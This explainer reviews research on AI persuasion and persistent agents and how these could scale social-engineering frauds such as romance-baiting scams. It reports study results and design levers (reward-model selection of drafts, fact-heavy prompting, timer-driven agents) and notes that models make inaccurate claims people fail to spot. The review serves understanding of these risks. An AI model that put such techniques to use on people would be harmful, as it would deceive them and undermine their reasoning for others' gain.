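# Persuasion and persistence in AI agents, and their use in mass social engineering

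## Persuasion, persistence and social engineering: the basic ideas

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Nearly all of it now runs on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text and can hold a typed conversation on almost any subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models beat champion debaters at arguing about policy and professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Developers have also been giving models memory, tools and the ability to start conversations, so that one program can stay in touch with one person for days or weeks. Fraud is an obvious use for this combination of abilities, because a confidence trick requires someone both convincing and persistent. Until recently, only a person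 could do that work, and only for a limited number of hours a day.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is the broadest term, covering any attempt, honest or not, to change a belief or an action through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) classes both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of it. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, and deception is a special case of it. Many real messages combine rational persuasion and manipulation.

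A charity appeal can be rational persuasion. The charity gives the price of a mosquito net, cites the trials in which nets prevented malaria, and asks for ten pounds. The reader can check the claims, think about what else ten pounds would buy, and decline. If the charity also says that the appeal closes at midnight, when it has no closing date, the false deadline leaves the reader less time to think without giving any further reason to donate.

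That is manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as influencing a decision by getting round or weakening the person's capacity to reason. The Google DeepMind study lists eight manipulative cues to look for in a model's messages, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The false deadline wrongs the reader even if she deletes the email, because the charity tried to stop her thinking clearly. The outcome is harmful only if she acts on the deadline and acting was against her interest. Honest persuasion can end badly too, since people can reason well from incomplete facts.

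People disagree about where manipulation begins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often describe it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. That description covers a false deadline but not nagging, which *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) lists among ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as trickery and others as pressure that falls short of coercion, while Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that either deception or playing on a supposed weakness is enough. His definition doesn't explain what the two have in common, which is a fair philosophical objection, but it is still the most useful one for studying scams. A scammer can do both, and a program that keeps writing after a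 refusal can exert pressure without lying.

Social engineering has a narrower aim. The entry *social engineering* in the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards agency, includes deceiving a person into revealing sensitive information, gaining unauthorised access, or committing fraud by winning the person's confidence and trust. In a fake bank call, for example, the caller claims to work in the bank's fraud department, warns that thieves are emptying the account, and tells the customer to move her savings to a "safe" account at once. He uses fear and false urgency, as a manipulative fundraiser might, but he is trying to steal her money, and his whole request depends on a lie about who he is. Phishing is the same kind of deception carried out through a fake message, usually an email with a link to a fake website. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient using facts about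 that person.

### Persistence towards a person

Persistence here means continuing to pursue one goal with one person despite silence, doubt or refusal, over many messages or days. If the customer hangs up on the fake bank, a persistent caller doesn't give up but rings the next morning, refers to yesterday's conversation and tries a different explanation.

Repetition might work by wearing people down. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a tired target may form intentions that do not reflect what she values, because her resistance to temptation has run out. But long contact alone does not guarantee much influence. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on one policy whenever the conversation allowed. Over eight weeks it shifted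 their attitudes by about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive chat did in the same sample. One likely reason is that the stealth conversations contained less about the policy. Sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A scammer who keeps returning to the same request is doing something different, so the result is more a reason not to equate duration with persuasive force than a measure of what persistence can do.

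Persistence has a separate, older meaning in computer security. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques, defines it as the methods intruders use to keep access to a system when the machine restarts or its owner changes the passwords. One method is to add a hidden program that runs at every start-up. This kind of persistence is directed at a machine, whose owner may never hear from the intruder, while the fake bank needs a person to keep picking up the phone. One attack can involve both kinds, as when a scammer pesters an employee until she gives up a password, then uses it to enter her employer's network and stay there.

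### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A plain chatbot responds only when someone writes to it. It can process only a limited amount of text at once and does not track the time between messages. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had to build extra software around a model to overcome these limits when they wanted it to keep up a week-long acquaintance by text message.

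An agent is a language model run by software that gives it tools, memory and a goal, and lets it take many steps without a person directing each one. Memory usually means stored notes and summaries of earlier conversations, which the software adds to the model's input before it next writes. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to search the web, read a file or send a message. A simple timer can let an agent start a conversation. When the timer goes off, the software runs the model, which reads its notes and either writes to the person or does not.

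Personal agents that keep their memory and tools from one session to the next became mainstream in early 2026 with the release of OpenClaw, a free framework for building them, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). These agents connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Their makers call them "persistent", meaning that an agent continues to exist between sessions, whether or not it keeps pursuing people.

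Whether an agent keeps contacting people depends partly on choices its developer makes beforehand. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and written instructions (prompts) of twelve open-source projects, including companions that act as a friend or partner and assistants that help with tasks. Some treated a user's silence as a reason to send a message. A refusal might or might not limit later messages, depending largely on whether the developer had put the limit in the code or in the prompt. A limit in the code prevents the program from sending the message, but the model may not follow a limit that is only in the prompt. Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, so their findings are about design rather than behaviour. Those findings still mean that an agent can persist without anything like human determination, and that the user cannot tell from the conversation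 what would make it stop.

### The three stages of a romance-baiting scam

Among frauds, persistence matters most in the romance-baiting scam, where the scammer builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of these scams, and divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

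1. **First contact (hook).** The scammer writes to large numbers of strangers, perhaps with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, and finds out in the first few exchanges who has money and who is receptive.
2. **Building trust (line).** For weeks or months the scammer sends frequent, personal messages in the character of an attractive and successful friend or partner. Talk of investing comes in gradually, in the guise of advice.
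3. **Taking the money (sinker).** The worker passes the victim to a senior colleague, who brings her onto a fraudulent investment site. She sees early gains and can often withdraw a little real money. Then come demands for larger deposits and, when she tries to get her money out, invented fees and frozen accounts.

Most of the work is conversation. In one division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, and many of these workers were victims of trafficking. A worker manages dozens of conversations at once. If each of those roughly 260 people kept 30 going, the division could hold about 7,800 at a time, and adding another would require hiring someone or dropping an existing conversation.

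So the scammers give up on people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because a worker could use those weeks on a better prospect. The limit on workers' hours has therefore capped the number of victims and protected sceptical people, probably without their knowing it. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) makes the same point about petty fraud: a scam that earns a few dollars a time is worth running only in volume, and volume used to mean paying people to talk. An agent that can hold any number of conversations loosens the cap on victims and has less reason to leave a doubter alone.

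### How researchers measure the effects

Much of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. An invented example shows how they produce their figures. A charity recruits 400 people and randomly assigns half of them to chat with an AI that argues for giving to flood relief. The other half have a control conversation, in which they chat with the same AI for the same length of time about a neutral subject, gardening. Afterwards, all 400 rate their agreement with "I ought to give to flood relief" from 0 to 100, and the charity asks each of them to donate £2 of their payment for taking part. The next day, it emails everyone a link to a page for monthly donations.

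| Outcome | After the flood-relief chat | After the gardening chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (0–100) | 62 | 53 | 9 points |
| Gave £2 when asked | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 points |
| Clicked the emailed link | 24 of 200 (12%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 4 points |
| Set up a monthly donation | 6 of 200 (3%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1 point |

The last column gives the effects in percentage points. In the persuasion group, 30% gave £2. This is the group's compliance rate, the share of people who did what the charity asked. The 12% who followed the link are its click rate, the share of people sent a message who click on the link. The AI accounts for only 10 points of the 30% compliance rate, because 20% of the gardeners also gave. The same result can be described as "50% more donors" or as an odds ratio of about 1.7 (60 givers to 140 non-givers, against 40 to 160).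 All three descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The difference in monthly donations, six people against four, could easily be chance.

What the control group does matters a good deal. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat like the one about gardening. In the DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the control group cards to read that favoured one side. Their figures therefore show what a conversation with the AI adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test. Gressel and colleagues compared the compliance rate for an AI chat partner with the rate for a human one. That shows the AI's advantage over a person, but not how many people would have agreed if a stranger had simply asked.

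### Opinion, click and loss

In the invented experiment the effect shrinks from the £2 gift to the click, and again from the click to the monthly donation. Effects on real outcomes may not follow such a regular pattern. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's support for a petition and whether they signed it on a separate website with their name and email address. The versions of the AI conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Signing a petition takes more effort than reporting an opinion, and donating also takes money.

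A scam may not need to change the victim's opinions. A customer who moves her savings at the request of someone posing as her bank still has the same views about banks and thieves, and is wrong only about who is calling.

A click is only an early step. The victim still has to type in a password or card number, the thief has to use it, and the bank has to fail to stop him, so many people who click lose nothing. Some victims never click a link and lose everything by transferring the money themselves.

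Loss is the outcome that matters in fraud and the hardest to study, because ethics boards won't let researchers defraud participants. Akbulut and colleagues instead had participants decide whether to give up part of a small bonus, and Gressel and colleagues had chat partners suggest that participants install a harmless app. Squire avoided human victims by having language models play both the seller and the buyer in a marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. She sorted the conversations by what happened to the buyer's money. This catches cases that a count of refusals would miss, such as when the seller model never refuses to play along but agrees to take payment on delivery, so the buyer doesn't pay in advance.

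Even a reliable count of victims doesn't show how much they lost. The fee in Squire's furniture scam was $70, while victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 100 of every 1,000 people paid the furniture fee, they would lose $7,000 in total. A single romance-baiting victim in the same group could lose more than ten times as much.

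## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and what makes it so

As late as 2025, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as humans. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that pooled seven experiments from 2023 to 2025, in which AI and humans were equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Where AI was more persuasive, it was being compared with online crowd workers, so those results are a poor guide to how it would compare with professional persuaders.

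Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested leading models against tournament winners, champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations about policy, and the models were more persuasive than each group.

### Contests against skilled people

The participants were paid recruits from the website Prolific. Each first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on three 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a model that held a control conversation. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. They had to complete at least two turns (a turn is one participant message and one reply) and could continue for up to ten. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again. The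 effects below are differences from the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. To find the first, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals by vote. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

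As an incentive, tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, set at £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay; top prize | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
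| 87 tournament winners | £24; £1,000 | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30; £1,000 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140; £1,000 | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Skill makes a difference, since the debaters moved opinion almost twice as far as the random laypeople. But the AI moved it by about 13 points, 1.5 times as far as the debaters.

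Group averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The most persuasive, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates pull extreme scores towards the group average, which is sensible when each person has held only a few conversations. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

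The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue and much larger among those who began by disagreeing, perhaps partly because people who already agree have little room to increase their support. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

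Some of the rules probably favoured the AI. To stop people from secretly using AI text, the software blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. The contest was also between strangers, in text, so it doesn't show how AI compares with a trusted friend, or with a good salesman in person.

### Coaching people and slowing the AI

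Board-game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

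The debaters changed their style. Their messages grew 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims (statements that can be tested against the facts, whether or not they are true). Their effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but this was only 1.0 point above their earlier result, and the difference could be chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The starting lead is 4.6 in the table because the table uses the AI's average score over three studies, while this comparison uses its score within each study.

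Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. In the first study, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'.

Controlling the length took some ingenuity, because models that were told to write a certain number of words tended to overshoot or undershoot. The researchers corrected for this by setting a new target every day:

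$$\text{new target} = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

*E* is the intended average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations completed. If the intended average were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average to 51.

With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The unlimited AI did 4.2 points better than the limited one. People talked to both versions for almost the same number of turns (6.4 for the limited AI and 6.5 for the unlimited one), so boredom with the slower version doesn't explain the difference. Conversations with the coached debaters lasted only 4.7 turns, so the limited AI wrote more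 in total than they did. That it did no better suggests the debaters were at least as persuasive per word. Because the researchers imposed both limits together, this test can't show how much of the AI's advantage comes from speed and how much from length.

An agent posing as a person on a messaging app can hardly send 300 words within a second of every message, and participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like. A scammer's agent would therefore probably have to give up the long, instant replies that put AI ahead of people. On policy questions, the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it could talk to any number of people at once.

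### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let the AI fit more information into a conversation. They had an automated system pick out every checkable claim and test it by searching the web. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. With the limits, participants also rated their partner's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by roughly half as much.

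Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. A statistical model that adjusted for the number of claims showed no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

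Thirteen group averages are not many, and a group that makes more claims may be better in other ways too. The researchers also can't say why claims work. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer series might be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person. Or people might take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

Psychological skill seems to matter less than one might expect. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

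Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75% of the differences in persuasion, while the total number of claims explained 89%. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, whose share of a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". They felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones.

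That somewhat favors fraudsters, whose stories are false to begin with. But the experiments concern arguments about public policy, so they apply most to the parts of a scam that rely on argument, such as the case for a supposedly excellent investment, and much less to affection, fear or obedience to a fake official.

### What is left after several months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than theirs.

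Any lasting effect is evidence that participants weren't merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since few people would keep doing that for ten months. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the human one. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, so this is evidence against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people before they can think. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, though people who had talked to AI were as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human.

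Still, most of the effect disappeared. That is a serious weakness for a political campaign, which has to hold on to voters until election day. A fraud that takes the money during the conversation doesn't need the effect to last. A scam that runs for weeks falls somewhere in between, and would have to keep renewing the victim's belief.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg had already led a larger study, with Tappin and colleagues, of why some AI persuaders do better than others. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and what it knew about the participant to estimate how much each contributes to persuasion.

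The paper's summary reports that post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and that prompting raised it by as much as 27%. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. For example, models told to "Be as persuasive as you can" shifted opinion by 8.34 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60. The difference, about 2.3 points, is 27% of 8.34. If average agreement in the control group was 50 out of 100, the first prompt would raise it to about 58 and the second to about 61.

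The 51% figure matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model whose effect rose from 5.93 points to 8.97. The gain of 3.04 points is about 51% of the starting effect, which was low. The other relative gains in this table are also the gain in points divided by the starting effect.

| Change | Effect before | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion post-training of Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 points | 3.0 points | 51% |
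| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) in place of the older one (August 2024) | 8.6 points | 3.1 points | 36% |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points | 27% |
| Ten times the computation in training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points (projected) | 15% |
| Persuasion post-training of commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points | 6% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

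Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two post-training methods, which they describe in detail in the preprint. The simpler one trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. It added 0.26 points, which could be chance. The successful method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far an exchange would move the participant's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

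Using a judge model to choose among drafts made Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is plausible, but the judge was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with participants who had rated their opinions before and after. A criminal would need substitutes for both that model and the data. Commercial models gained much less from the method, possibly because their drafts are too similar for the judge's choice to matter much.

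The study compared eight prompts for making the model persuasive. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, and the runner-up gained 1.4 points over the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing ties a policy to values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader spends a long time drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Either method might still work well for human persuaders, whose sympathy may seem more genuine than a machine's.

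**Model size.** The researchers measured size by the total computation used in a model's initial training. Across all models, each tenfold increase came with 1.6 more points of persuasion. Among commercial models, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The newer GPT-4o beat both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger. It also beat its predecessor by about 3 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. Evidently, a developer's work after the initial training can outweigh a large difference in size.

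**Personalisation.** Public worry about AI persuasion has often centred on tailored messages, as it did after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy claimed to target voters using their personal data. The study tested tailoring in three ways. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, such as age, education and party. In the third version, the judge had all this information when it chose between replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and the gain was below one point in every test.

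The researchers interpret the result as a sign that most people respond similarly to the same arguments, which would leave little to gain from tailoring them. An ordinary conversation also adapts to the listener, because the model answers the objections she raises, and knowing her age in advance adds little. Personal details may serve a different purpose in spear phishing, where they help make a false sender believable.

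This study also supports the explanation from the later contests that AI persuades by supplying information, and its evidence is stronger because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per additional claim. At that rate, removing 25 claims from the AI in the later contests should have reduced its persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The two studies differ in models and issues, but the smaller drop suggests that additional claims add less persuasion when the AI has already made many.

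### The loss of accuracy

In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims overall were rated accurate when fact-checked. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share.

When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Imitation training raised accuracy by about 5 points without making the models noticeably more persuasive.

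To estimate the effect of combining every advantage, the researchers also examined the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt, training and personalisation. In these conversations, the AI shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people in these conversations who had disagreed at the start, it shifted opinion by 26.1 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

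The study found evidence against the idea that the models persuade by lying. One group of participants talked to a large Llama model that had been instructed to use made-up information. The model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive (0.7 points less, which could be chance). False claims seem more like a by-product of pushing a model to produce many facts, because it starts to run short of true ones.

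The loss of accuracy does not seem inevitable either. In the later contests against debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. A developer who cares about accuracy can apparently make a persuasive model that is mostly right, but people who talk to an inaccurate one will not notice.

### Conversation or a single message

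A conversation takes far more of the target's time than a message does, so it should persuade more. The 2025 study tested this by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the model instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points more than reading its message, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points.

One month later, the conversation with GPT-4o had an effect of 3.17 points and the message one of 3.00, according to a table in the supplement from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The estimate for the message is rough, and anything from 1.5 to 4.5 points would fit the data. Even so, nearly all of the conversation's initial advantage seems to have gone within a month. The researchers write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the superiority of conversation, but they specify that they mean its immediate impact.

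Other experiments found no advantage for conversation even at the start. They include the smaller study *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which had more than 10,000 participants. In the second paper's first experiment, one group chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees that American states charge their residents. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the case from experience. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

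The second experiment used a newer model, three different issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did as well as a whole conversation with the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on the other.

The way these chatbots talked probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on training materials for canvassers, and asked the model to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport. That resembles deep canvassing, which did worse in the 2025 study than simply asking the model to be persuasive. In the median conversation of the first experiment, the AI also wrote only 258 words in total, fewer than the 294 that the later models put into a single reply. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, writing so little would have made these chatbots less persuasive.

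Comparisons of chatbots with single messages also tend to change the content along with the format. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, the chatbot mostly worked through each person's practical obstacles and taught facts about screening, while the single messages relied more on motivational language and social pressure. If one format does better in such a trial, the reason may be its content and have little to do with conversation itself.

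Evidence from real elections conflicts with Chen and colleagues' findings. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had models talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed minds, and Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political advertisements. Some of the difference may arise because Chen and colleagues tested advertisements under unusually favorable conditions. They made participants watch the advertisements and told them to pay careful attention, which few viewers do at home.

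A conversation full of information seems to persuade people more than a written message does when measured the same day, by perhaps 3 or 4 points, but nobody has shown that the advantage lasts. Conversation may be more useful to a scammer than to a campaigner because it also lets the scammer answer doubts and ask for things, which these experiments did not measure.

### Conversations people might not choose to have

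Nearly all of these results come from people who signed up for paid research and knew it might involve a conversation. People who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently if they had one, but the more obvious problem is that they might never have one.

The researchers have partly answered the first worry. Participants in the 2025 study could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so they weren't just putting up with the conversation. Reweighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education didn't change the main results. In the later contests, the AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. But reweighting can't add the people who never volunteer. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, their Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage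 than people recruited through advertisements.

The same team tested how hard it is to get ordinary people to talk with an AI about a political issue by advertising such chats on Meta's platforms. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. The team then offered $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages.

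From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that, outside the survey, the chatbot would keep its full effect and an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. Using the median, an advertisement that costs 5 cents per viewing would shift 0.7% of viewers, at a cost of about $7 per voter persuaded, which would make the chatbot far more expensive. The researchers treat their estimates as a way to set bounds, and they consider chatbots harder to use at scale for now.

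Dislike of AI could be another obstacle. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them and then to imagine hearing from a campaign on the other side. They randomly varied whether the message came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

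People judged the AI version less acceptable, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale in both countries. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, thought worse of the organisation behind it, and expected to avoid the campaign in future. An open intention to persuade also bothered them, and raised the sense of threat three to five times as much as the use of AI did. The researchers had predicted that AI and open persuasion together would bother people more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no sign of this, and in Britain several results went in the opposite direction.

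Despite this disapproval, average willingness to talk was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, with no measurable difference between the AI and the human in either country. Participants were only imagining the encounter, and the response to the Meta advertisements suggests that people might be less willing in a real one. But once a conversation has begun, disapproval doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, half of the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and half claimed to be human, and the two kinds were equally persuasive.

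Several writers doubt that any of this has changed much outside the laboratory yet. Tadepalli argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use these models, so if they were as powerful as the experiments imply, the results should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of such results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend beyond the lab, and adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities far less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than success in a conversation.

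The lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that there are none, because they would be hard to see. Covert campaigns are designed to leave no trace, and a lasting shift in opinion of one or two points would be difficult to distinguish from the effects of other influences. There is better evidence that reaching people is difficult. In the eight-week stealth experiment, for example, even regular users gave the chatbot few openings to talk about policy.

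A political campaign must find people willing to discuss policy with a machine. Scammers also need people to talk to them, but they can pretend to be a lonely stranger, a recruiter or a bank, and offer a conversation that the target has some reason to want.

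## From changed opinions to actions

Once a target is talking, a scammer needs them to do something, such as send money, read out a code or install a program. Studies of opinion don't show whether an AI that can change people's minds can also get them to act, so some researchers now end the conversation with a request. So far they have asked only for small things, namely a signature, a pound or an answer in a quiz.

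### Signing a petition

The largest of these tests is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults over two experiments. Participants spent about seven minutes chatting with a model about a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition, the treatment of pigs or the ban on work for asylum seekers. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

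Participants counted as having signed the petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and pressed a button. The persuasive conversation raised the share who did all this by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

The models, some of the petitions and most of the prompts changed between the two experiments. One prompt, which asked for facts about the issue, appeared in both, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. The new prompts therefore probably don't explain the whole increase.

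The first experiment also measured actions that took money or effort. Participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation increased their average donation to the organisation by 8p. They could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, but most of the evidence for this increase came from a single petition, on child poverty. These effects look weak compared with the effect on signatures, but the model had only been trying to persuade people to sign.

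### Why agreement did not predict signing

Hackenburg and colleagues compared different versions of the AI to see whether those that changed more minds also got more signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight versions in the second, it was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few versions. With only eight, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

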